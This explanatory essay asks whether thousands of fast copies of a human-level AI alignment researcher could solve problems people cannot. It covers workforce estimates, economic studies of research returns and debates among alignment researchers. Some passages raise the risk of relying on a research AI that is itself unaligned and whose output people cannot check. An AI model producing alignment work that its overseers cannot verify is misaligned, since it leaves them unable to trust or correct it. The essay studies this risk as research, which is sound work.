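# Whether many fast human-level AI researchers can solve problems humans cannot

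## The claim and the questions that decide it

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The hard part is doing this for systems more capable than people. A standard way to train a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those they rated highly. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. The company's post *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) warned that people will not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than they are, and that OpenAI's own techniques would therefore not work for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

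Few people work on this problem, and AI companies may build such systems before those people finish. Many safety plans therefore involve handing the research to AI. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results on alignment problems with little human direction. Because a trained model is a set of computer files, a company can run thousands of copies if it can pay for the chips. Researchers disagree about whether thousands of these agents could solve problems that human researchers cannot.

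### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the claim runs like this:

1. An AI system does alignment research about as well as a good human researcher.
2. Its developer can run many copies of it at once.
3. Each copy thinks faster than a human.
4. So the copies together do decades of human research in months.
5. So they solve alignment problems that people would not have solved in time.

Most of the disagreement is about steps 4 and 5, the two steps introduced by "so". Step 4 is an inference from an amount of labour to an amount of progress, and step 5 is an inference from that progress to the solution of a particular problem.

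An invented example shows how much step 4 assumes. Suppose a company runs 1,000 parallel copies (instances of one model working at the same time), each with a serial speedup of 10, meaning it finishes a chain of thought ten times faster than a person would. A naive count gives 10,000 researcher-years of work every year, where a researcher-year is the work one human researcher does in a year. A team of 500 people would need 20 years to do that much. The compression factor, which is the time human researchers would need for a body of work divided by the time the AI workforce needs, is therefore 20. But that holds only if the thousandth copy contributes as much as the first and no copy ever has to wait for anything.

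Proponents have had much larger speedups in mind. Jan Leike, then co-leading the alignment effort at OpenAI, said in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) that automated researchers might do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an overview that draws on the interview, calculates how much of the work AI would have to take over. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a fraction *p* of the work instantly, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. Automating half the work therefore gives at most a factor of 2, and automating 99.9% of it gives at most a factor of 1,000. Doing a thousand years of work in one week is a factor of about 52,000, so people could keep only about one part in 52,000 of the work.

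The overview also gives a less extreme scenario, in which the AI writes papers that would each take a person 100 hours, and a person reads and judges each one in an hour. This would speed up research by a factor of 100, to roughly two years of research a week. If a sound judgement takes ten hours, the factor drops to ten.

"About as well as a good human" is a slightly odd working assumption, because no AI system has a human's profile of skills. Current systems are far better than people at some research tasks and worse at others. These strengths and weaknesses also change quickly. In 2023, Leike's example of a weakness was arithmetic. He pictured AI automating research task by task rather than replacing people one by one, with people moving to whatever AI still did badly. If so, a system that has reached human level at its weakest research task is already well above human level at many others.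 Until then, people still do that task, and by Amdahl's law it limits how much AI can speed up research overall.

### From Bostrom to Superalignment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. His example was a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which an emulation at ten thousand times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one at a million times does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation over a wide range of general tasks. The forum entry *Collective superintelligence* takes this definition from the book. Steps 2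 and 3 of the argument combine the two kinds of superintelligence.

Having more researchers is not interchangeable with having faster ones, though. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one. A group does best when the task splits into parts, but its members have to spend time communicating.

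Bostrom also described quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster at the tasks they can do. Can enough speed and enough copies substitute for quality? He answered that speed, copies and quality differ in what they make possible directly, but that each could eventually lead to the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. Much of the later case for automated alignment research relies on that idea.

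Leike gave it a practical form in 2022, when he proposed that researchers first aim for a "minimal viable product" rather than try to solve alignment once and for all. In start-ups, the term means the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. He later said that you solve the problem for a system about as clever as yourself "and then you run that a lot".

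In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since made the fullest case for this route. His standard is tougher than Leike's, requiring AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He compares a path where people work out on their own how to build an aligned superintelligence with one where they build the research AI first. He argues that anyone who could build the aligned superintelligence could also build the research AI, so the second path can work whenever the first can, and may work even when the first can't.

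People must align the research AI before they can trust its work on alignment. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* argues that the plan depends on whether this is easier than aligning a superintelligence. If it is just as hard, the plan replaces one hard problem with another. Daniel Filan raised the same concern when he interviewed Leike. He said that a system creative enough for the work, able to plan and expert in how AI goes wrong already sounds dangerous, and that if people could build it safely, there might be no alignment problem left for it to solve. Leike replied that the order in which AI systems acquire skills is an empirical question, and that a system could be very useful while doing only small, well-defined tasks. Filan saw a tension between small tasks and automating 99.9% of the research, since much of the difficulty is working out what an aligned AI requires. Leike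 answered that people could put the larger goal in the model's instructions and judge each direction it proposes. That keeps the system's own planning horizon short but leaves much of the judgement to people.

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale it up. The company gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

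The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining group of about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen sources that the team never received close to the promised amount and that company leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source told him that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it never came near running a large automated workforce, so its end is little evidence of whether one would succeed. Its end does bear on step 2, because copies run on chips that other teams in the company also want.

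### Three meanings of "cannot"

The claim that AI researchers will solve problems humans cannot may mean that humans would solve them eventually, but not before somebody builds a superintelligence. This is what proponents mostly mean. Carlsmith's central promise is that people with a capable research AI could do at least as well as they would have alone, and much faster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about alignment, does not think the problem is beyond human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he thinks alignment has to work on the "first critical try", because a failure with a powerful enough system leaves nobody to try again. Extra labour can shorten the hundred years, but it is much less clear that it can replace the retries. Nate Soares, his co-author, doubts that extra labour would even save time, because in his experience skilled alignment researchers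 do not "stack": each new one tends to set off in a new direction. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses directing AI to solve alignment in chapter 11, listed in the book's online resources as "An Alchemy, Not a Science". The chapter covers how AI companies approach alignment.

"Cannot" may also mean that the solution needs an idea that no human has and that more years of the same kind of thinking would not produce. Leike allowed for this in 2022, when he wrote that people might be unable to find a complete solution. If so, an AI no better than a human researcher ought to get stuck where humans do. One reply is that a huge number of attempts turns up ideas that a small field would miss. Leike instead told Filan that he wanted the first automated researchers to align their own successors, which would bring more brain power to the next round. He did not expect them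 to start on superintelligence right away. On this account, no human-level copy needs to have the missing idea. Each generation only has to get the next one right, though an early error would presumably carry over to later generations.

Carlsmith concedes it is possible in principle that no amount of top-human-level research would be enough, even if it produced more capable successors. People would then have to refrain from building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers.

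The AI might also produce a solution that no human can recognise as one. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, raises this worry in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some of them in green ink. If people hand alignment research to an AI, Wentworth writes, "we would then be The Client, and probably a very ignorant one". Such a client also doesn't notice that an attempt has failed, and so doesn't know what to correct on the next one.

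Leike argues that judging research is easier than doing it. OpenAI's goal required a solution to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. How hard that is depends on the kind of research. Experiments can settle questions in empirical alignment research, and Carlsmith expects people to judge it about as well as they judge other science. Conceptual alignment research relies mainly on argument and judgement, such as about what to measure and what a result implies, and he thinks humans have a much weaker record there.

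The two sides can easily end up arguing about different questions. A calculation that AI would save thirty years is a good answer to someone worried about the deadline, but it doesn't address Wentworth's objection.

### The questions, in order

Judging a plan of this kind requires answering six questions. Their order matters because a large number at the start can shrink to almost nothing later.

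1. How much labour is there? The count starts from the chips available and the share of them that goes to alignment, and ends in researcher-years.

2. What do the numbers add? Two researchers who have the same idea in the same week have done one researcher's work. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect: output per researcher falls when more people work at once, because their work overlaps. Copies of one model might overlap more than people do.

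3. What does speed add? A copy that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for its experiments. Leike pointed out in 2023 that the largest training runs usually take a few months.

4. Is the missing idea within reach? One measure is coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one of a given number of attempts. While coverage keeps rising, more attempts can make up for a lack of insight. Where it levels off, the problems left over need something else.

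5. Who chooses the direction? Research taste is skill at choosing which questions, ideas and experiments will pay off before anyone has tried them. Leike counted these choices among the work that was specific to alignment and that his team would have to learn to automate. If the copies lack taste, people must supply it at human speed.

6. Who can check the output? An outcome-gradable task is one whose result a computer can score, such as a benchmark or a formal proof. A fuzzy task has no clear criterion of success, and competent experts may disagree about the result. Experiments in which AI agents do alignment research, which began to appear in 2026, give some evidence on both. Where the task is fuzzy, a thousand copies can finish their papers in a day and the plan still moves only as fast as somebody can tell which of them are right.

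## Counting the workforce: how many copies and how fast

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model generates its output one token at a time, and a given set of chips can produce only so many per second, so tokens are a convenient unit for AI labour. Three numbers turn them into researchers:

researchers = (*T* ÷ *k*) × *h*

Here *T* is the number of tokens per second that all the copies generate together, *k* is the number of tokens that replace one second of a human researcher's work, and *h* corrects for working hours. A person works about eight hours a day and a chip can run for all 24, so *h* is 3. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, also accounts for weekends off, which raises *h* to about 4.2. Running the copies for a year gives *hT*/*k* researcher-years.

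The formula doesn't include the speed of a single copy. A hundred fast copies and a thousand slow ones do the same amount of work if they generate the same number of tokens, but the fast copies finish any one line of thought sooner.

### Finnveden's estimate

In 2023, Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how much alignment research a cautious group of AI developers could do with each month of lead over its competitors. In his scenario, the group keeps advancing until a further step would risk an AI takeover. It then stops improving its models and puts everything into alignment research until the others catch up.

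His inputs were:

- All the copies together generate about 20 million tokens per second (23 million before rounding). A model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips, as of early 2023, could generate this much if the same chips then ran copies of it.
- One copy generates about 50 tokens per second.
- 100 tokens replace one second of a researcher's work, and ten copies produce them side by side, ten tokens each.

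A team of ten copies therefore does one second of research in a fifth of a second, a serial speedup of 5. Because it also works round the clock, it does 15 months of a person's work in each calendar month. Finnveden then divided 23 million by 100 to get 230,000, and divided that by 15 to get his headline figure of about 15,000 researchers working for 15 months per month of lead.

The last step contains an error, because the 15 is corrected for working hours and the 230,000 is not. Correcting the 230,000 as well makes it 690,000 and gives 46,000 researchers. Counting the copies directly gives the same result, since 23 million tokens per second at 50 per copy is 460,000 copies, or 46,000 teams of ten. His inputs imply about 57,500 researcher-years per month of lead, compared with about 19,000 from his published figure.

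A factor of three is small next to the uncertainty in *k*. Finnveden admitted that he had more or less made up the 100 tokens. If the true number is 1,000, the labour falls tenfold, and no other input could change it as much. The split into ten streams was also a guess, but it affects only the number of researchers and their speed, not the total labour. If a researcher's thinking has to happen in one sequence of 100 tokens, the same chips give 460,000 researchers who each do a month and a half of work per month. A project that would take a human 15 months would then take ten months instead of one.

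He also considered a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power, in four months instead of twelve. Developers usually split extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more data, so each copy would need about 32 times as much computing power to run. But the developer would own 3,000 times as many chips, so it could run nearly 100 times as many copies, or 1.5 million researchers by his uncorrected count.

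### The same count with 2026 figures

Finnveden's guess of 50 tokens per second is still roughly right. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports spot checks of 30 to 35 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The total number of tokens has changed far more. Epoch AI modelled how many tokens all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its newest generation, could have produced at the end of 2025 when running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model. The result depends heavily on context, the amount of text a copy works with at once. It was 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000.

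Scaling this down to one laboratory takes three steps.

1. OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.74 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips at the end of 2025, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Blackwell chips came to about 8.6 million on the same scale, so OpenAI had the equivalent of a fifth of them.
2. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, as Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates. Raw computing power grew only 2.6 times. Half a year at the faster rate multiplies the total by about 2.1, if the laboratory grew in line with the world.
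3. Kimi K2.6 is cheaper to run than the best closed models. GPT-5.5 costs customers 7.5 times as much per output token, and Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit margin. The real cost is then nearly four times as high, which cuts the number of tokens to about a quarter.

Together these come to roughly a tenth of the worldwide figures. The other two inputs are the share of the laboratory's chips used for alignment research and the number of tokens in a researcher's working day. At Finnveden's rate of 100 tokens per second, an eight-hour day comes to 2.9 million tokens.

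| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context per copy (tokens) | 128,000 | 25,000 | 8,000 |
| Whole laboratory, tokens per second | 50 million | 600 million | 2 billion |
| Share for alignment research | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Tokens per researcher-workday | 8 million | 2.9 million | 0.8 million |
| Copies, at 35 tokens per second each | 14,000 | 860,000 | 11 million |
| Equivalent human researchers | 5,400 | 900,000 | 43 million |

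The high case is 8,000 times the low one. Context accounts for a factor of 40, the alignment share for 20 and the tokens per workday for 10. The high case is best read as an upper bound, because it assumes a context of 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words, and an agent that could see only that much text at once could hardly keep track of a research project.

The middle case is probably too generous as well. Li and Bye estimate that agents on today's most capable models, using the memory chips that manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027, could supply the weekly hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If one laboratory had a tenth of those chips and gave 5% of its share to alignment, alignment would get the hours of 0.7 to 3.5 million employees. The 860,000 copies in the middle case, running nonstop, supply the hours of 3.6 million, a year and a half earlier. A cautious planner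 would divide the middle case by five or ten, which still leaves around 100,000 researchers, far more than the field has now.

In the middle case, each copy does about one person's work, because it writes faster than a person thinks but needs many more tokens for the same task. Such a workforce is very large but not especially fast.

### More copies or faster ones

To generate a token, the chips have to read the model from memory, which is 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. One reading can serve many copies at once, so companies run copies in batches. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, which ignores real-world losses, one copy alone on a rack of 72 chips would generate about 1,150 tokens per second. If 870 copies share the rack, each still generates about 770, and the rack's total output is hundreds of times higher than with one copy. Beyond that point the chips are calculating all the time,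 so the total stops growing and doubling the number of copies halves the speed of each.

The speed gained by removing copies depends on how many the rack starts with. On a very crowded rack, removing copies speeds up the rest without reducing total output. On a rack with 870 copies, removing nine in ten makes the rest only 1.4 times faster and cuts total output by six-sevenths. With a larger context of 25,000 tokens, the turning point comes at only about 130 copies.

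The speed of a single copy is also limited. Epoch AI fitted its model to real measurements and found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token, which alone would limit a copy to 200 tokens per second. Developers partly get around this with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, projected about a million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of a leading company's computing power. Epoch AI uses a conversion that puts human thinking at roughly eight tokens per second. At that rate, 50 times human speed is about 400 tokens per second, around ten times what customers got from the leading models in May 2026. The forecast does at least state the number of copies, their speed and their share of computing power together, as any such projection should.

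Smaller models also allow more copies, which usually run faster. Li and Bye calculate that the hardware shipped through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents on the efficient but less capable DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with tens to hundreds of millions on the most capable models. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, waiting a year buys a much larger workforce of the same ability for the same money.

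The planner must also decide how each copy uses its tokens. Ten attempts at a problem use about as many tokens as one attempt ten times as long, but the long attempt takes more compute per token because it fills up the context. Separate attempts can also run at the same time. They make sense when someone can easily pick out the best result, but they are a poor substitute for one long attempt when each step depends on the one before. Repeated attempts also reduce the number of questions the workforce can cover. A hundred thousand researcher-equivalents who make ten attempts at each question cover no more questions than ten thousand who make one.

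### The share that goes to alignment

Finnveden's group gives alignment research everything it has. With a 5% share, his corrected 46,000 researchers become 2,300.

No company is near his assumption. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and development and half to run its products, according to Epoch AI. A 5% share of the total would be a tenth of its research and development computing power, and the 20% it once pledged to its Superalignment team would be two-fifths. Epoch AI also finds signs that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold, so each chip a company gives to alignment costs it more and more in lost sales.

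A halt to capability research would not automatically free chips for safety either. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Finnveden's scenario needs someone with the authority to move the freed chips to alignment, and preferably a commitment to do so made before the halt.

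Companies give most of their human researchers capability work, and the simplest prediction is that they will do the same with AI researchers. A small share working on alignment might still be enough, because if that share stays at 5% while the workforce grows a hundredfold, the number of alignment researchers also grows a hundredfold. Whether that is enough depends on whether the alignment problem gets harder faster than the workforce grows.

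### When tokens per unit of work are a guess

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from 2025, shows how much the choice of *k* can change a count on the same hardware. OpenAI's models were then generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. One method divides this by the number of tokens a person thinks in a working day, which is 240,000 at about 380 words per minute, and gives 80 million workers. A second method uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. An older method divides the available computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's and gives about 100,000. Epoch AI combined the first two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

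The METR figure is the best of these for research because it is based on finished work. However, it covers only software tasks, and multiplying an hour by eight assumes that a day-long task is equivalent to eight one-hour tasks in a row. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* proposes tracking whether the number of tokens per human workday stays between the low millions and the low tens of millions. At 30 million tokens per workday, the low case in the table would fall from 5,400 researchers to about 1,400.

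Hours of running time are easier to measure, but they can also mislead, because they count time regardless of what the agent achieves. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of a running agent, for every workday of human labour. At that rate, a hypothetical 2,000 researchers would use 6,200 agent-workdays a day. The 14,000 copies in the low case, running around the clock, would supply about 42,000. So the hardware could support a far larger workforce than researchers at a leading laboratory had found work for, although Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds that the gap is closing quickly.

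*k* also varies from task to task, which an average doesn't show. By the thinking-speed measure, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person to translate a text, but it can need several times more than a person to debug code. A planner could measure *k* for alignment by giving the model projects that human researchers have already finished and counting the tokens it uses on those it completes to the same standard. This method gives no value of *k* to put into the formula for projects the model never completes.

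## What adding researchers has done for the rate of discovery

Even by cautious estimates, a leading laboratory has enough chips to run the equivalent of around 100,000 researchers working on alignment. Economists have studied how the rate of discovery in human science changes with the number of researchers, because long-run growth depends on it. Most of their estimates imply that progress rises proportionally much less than the number of researchers, but how much less is uncertain.

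### The idea production function

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses an equation of this form:

new ideas per year = θ × *R*^λ × *A*^φ

Here *R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas, and θ is a constant that sets the units. Economists call this an idea production function.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add when they all work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas. If λ is between 0 and 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which is called the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 0, extra researchers add nothing. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the rate of new discoveries. If φ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier because researchers can build on them. If φ is negative, past discoveries have used up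 the easy ideas, so each new one takes more work.

If the number of researchers in a field suddenly rose 1,000-fold, the field's output would rise about 178-fold with a λ of 0.75, 32-fold with a λ of 0.5 and 6-fold with a λ of 0.25.

The equation makes it easier to judge a plan with a deadline, because the speedup from adding researchers doesn't depend on φ. *N* times as many researchers reach a fixed amount of knowledge *N*^λ times sooner, as long as the human workforce in the comparison would have stayed the same size. Both workforces have to get through the same ideas, so φ slows or speeds them equally.

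Making researchers faster, unlike adding more of them, causes no extra overlap, so if everybody works ten times faster, the field reaches its goal ten times sooner. The invented company, with 1,000 copies at ten times human speed, had a naive compression factor of 20 compared with a team of 500 people. With λ at 0.5, the factor becomes 10 × √2, or about 14. If the company had the same labour in the form of 10,000 copies at human speed, the factor would be √20, or about 4.5. Extra speed therefore helps more than extra copies, at least until the fast copies have to wait for experiments.

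φ matters when the time is fixed and the question is how far the field gets. Imagine a technology that improves by 5% a year and then has 32 times the research output for one year. If φ is −2, which is roughly Jones's figure for the US economy on the assumption that λ is 1, the technology ends the year 1.8 times as good. If φ is 0.8, his figure for computer chips on the same assumption, it ends the year four times as good. In each case it has gone as far as the original workforce would have gone in 32 years. Nobody has a unit for the stock of alignment ideas, so nobody can estimate φ for alignment in this way.

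### Why steady progress takes more and more researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That number grew about 35% a year for decades, but sustaining the rate came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper finds similar patterns in crop yields, new drugs and deaths from cancer and heart disease. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen.

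These studies measure results, such as denser chips and longer lives, which makes them better evidence than paper counts, but they don't measure conceptual breakthroughs. A doubling of transistors on a chip counts the same whether it came from one new idea in physics or many small improvements in manufacturing.

The growth rates also don't show that researchers got in one another's way. Chip research grew by about 7% a year while chip density grew by 35%, and many combinations of λ and φ in the equation fit those two rates equally well. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.8, researchers never overlap, but each percentage gain is harder than the last. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9, researchers overlap a great deal, and the ideas get harder more slowly. For a workforce a thousand times larger, the first combination gives a compression factor of 1,000 and the second gives a factor of 32.

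### What economists have found for λ

The same difficulty affects most attempts to estimate λ. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used the same US data as Bloom and colleagues, covering 1948 to 2014. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely (their correlation is 0.974) that 67 years of data held about as much information on λ as three independent observations. Their best estimate was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so they could not statistically rule out that λ is zero, in which case the number of researchers would have made no difference. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes researchers drove US productivity growth must have reasons from outside this dataset, not that researchers are useless.

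Erdil and colleagues got a much tighter estimate from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured progress by the fall in the computing power the program needs to play at a given strength, and research input by the number of tests contributors ran each day on proposed changes. Testing and progress moved together less closely than the US series did, so the data could separate λ from φ. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. Measuring input in tests rather than people may be a closer match for AI agents that run experiments all day. But chess programming is an outcome-gradable task in which contributors make many small improvements. Contributors may also have run more tests when the work looked promising, and the researchers could not correct for that.

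Older studies mostly give low values. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates and found an average of around 0.2. They also found some evidence of publication bias, and estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research input as labour. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.56, most from studies of patents.

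| Source | Measure of progress | λ | Output from 1,000 times the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and Neves | Various | about 0.2 | 4 times |
| *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&amp;D* | Mostly patents | 0.10 to 0.56 | 2 to 48 times |
| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish | Computing power saved | 0.39 | 15 times |
| Erdil and colleagues, US economy | Productivity | 1.33 | 10,000 times |

The λ above 1 in the last row would mean that researchers help one another more than they overlap. That is possible, but the standard error is so large that the data provide almost no evidence either way, so the estimate is a poor basis for planning. Erdil and colleagues also studied four areas of software, including computer vision and linear programming, and got middle estimates between 1.3 and 2.1. The 90% intervals started at roughly 0.2 or 0.4 and ended between 6 and 11.

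The exponent λ may also not hold for increases in labour far larger or faster than those in the data. US research effort grew 23-fold over some eighty years, whereas the plans in question would multiply a field's labour by hundreds or thousands within a year or two. If a field of 500 people gained 100,000 researcher-equivalents, its labour would grow about 200-fold. That would speed the field up 53 times with λ at 0.75, 14 times at 0.5 and three times at 0.2. A planner could reasonably work with 0.5, but should check whether the plan still makes sense at 0.2.

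Forecasts of AI progress also depend on the strength of the stepping-on-toes effect, the diminishing returns to parallel labour. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models a loop in which AI improves AI software, and whether progress accelerates in the model depends partly on this effect. A commenter on the paper objected that they saw no justification for its estimate of the effect. Given the evidence above, any single value would be hard to justify.

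Researchers also need equipment. In the historical data, laboratories and computers grew along with the number of scientists, while a company that uses its chips to run more copies of an AI researcher may have fewer left for experiments. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, used US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to estimate how easily research labour can replace research equipment. Their elasticity of substitution was 0.7 to 0.8, and any value below 1 means that labour is a poor replacement. In the standard formula, with an elasticity of 0.75 and equal weight on labour and equipment, 1,000 times the labour with the same equipment gives only six times the output, and no amount of labour gives more than eight times. The equal weights are an assumption, but other weights would also give a ceiling. This limit would apply fully to empirical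 alignment research and less to conceptual work, which needs little equipment.

### Large fields, large teams and new ideas

If solving alignment requires a new idea, averages like these may not show what matters most, because a larger field could produce more of everything except breakthroughs. Several studies have looked for signs of this in citations.

Johan Chu and James Evans, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that in larger fields, a greater share of citations went to papers that were already famous. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers collected about 9% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17% when it published 100,000. The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields.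 The correlation between one year's top-50 ranking and the next was about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

Chu and Evans suggest that scientists with too much to read fall back on well-known papers, and that new ideas arrive too fast for any to gain a following. If so, adding researchers can slow the spread of good ideas even if it produces more of them. But their evidence comes from citations, which measure attention. A field may keep citing the same old papers because they were right, and a breakthrough that few people cite would not show up in the data. AI researchers could read far more than people can, so the overload might not affect them, but it would still affect the people who have to decide which of their results to act on.

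Other researchers have tried to measure novelty more directly, using a score for how "disruptive" a paper is. The idea is that a paper that changes its field makes the earlier work less relevant, so later authors cite it without citing its sources. The score is

(*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. It runs from −1, for work that only develops what came before, to 1.

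Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied this score to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). As teams grew from one person to 50, their papers fell by 70 percentile points in the disruption ranking. Differences in topic and research design between small and large teams explained only a little of this drop. Most of it appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams. Papers that won their authors a Nobel Prize ranked near the top, which suggests that the score has some connection to breakthroughs. But the study compares teams rather than fields, and someone with a thousand AI researchers could run them as several hundred small teams.

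*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) reported the bleakest result. It found that the average disruption score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad area of science. It also found that the number of highly disruptive works each year stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew enormously. Taken at face value, this would put λ close to zero for the kind of idea that alignment may need.

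Vincent Holst and colleagues challenged the result in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). Many database records list no references for a paper, often because nobody entered them. With no references, *b* and *c* are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such records are more common among older papers, and when Holst and colleagues removed them, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains after they account for these records. The finding that the number of highly disruptive works held steady looks especially doubtful, because the faulty records all score at the top of the scale. It would be unwise to rely much on the original study in either direction.

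Chu and Evans's finding doesn't depend on the disruption score, and it is the most relevant of the three to a field that suddenly grows. None of these studies counts conceptual breakthroughs, though. A better test would compare a list of breakthroughs that experts agree on with the number of people working in each field at the time.

### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Based on his experience in the field, Nate Soares doubts that four times as many alignment researchers would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He argues that the people able to lead research each follow their own intuition about where a solution lies. Adding John Wentworth to the field, for example, does not speed up Eliezer Yudkowsky's work or Paul Christiano's. Soares roughly guesses that assistants and a few like-minded colleagues might double one leader's speed. He has tried to get several leaders to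 work in the same direction and failed.

Soares illustrates the worry with a toy model in which every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of work. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader began, however many others join. He calls the model crude and accepts that extra people help a little, since some approaches take less time than others.

The most damaging objection is that parallel work exploits this variation but cannot shorten the minimum time an approach needs. Suppose each approach has the same chance of succeeding in any given year, with an average wait of 30 years. With 100 independent approaches, the first success comes after 30/100 of a year on average, or less than four months. That is the same hundredfold speedup that perfect teamwork would give. But if no approach can succeed in under ten years and the average stays at 30, the first success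 takes an average of 10.2 years with 100 approaches and just over ten with 1,000.

So the disagreement is largely about how long the shortest workable path is, which no one knows. Past discoveries are a poor guide because their histories seldom show how much faster they could have been made.

Some of Soares's critics think most directions lead nowhere and nobody can tell which until somebody has tried them, so it is good that researchers spread out. If each direction independently has a 1% chance of being right, 100 directions give a 63% chance that at least one is right, and 300 give 95%. Others point out that failed directions also help, because a newcomer can read about them and start closer to the answer. Soares makes a related but more pessimistic argument that the workable paths may be visible only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier ones. In that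 case, the generations have to follow each other in order.

A few critics blame the habits of alignment researchers. In most academic subjects it is hard to publish a concept that somebody else has already developed, so researchers have to build on existing work, but alignment researchers have often preferred to develop their own versions. If that is the cause, getting researchers' efforts to stack is a matter of management and incentives, and an AI workforce could do much better than the people Soares tried to organise, because a copy will usually work on the direction it is given.

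### Copies compared with a growing profession

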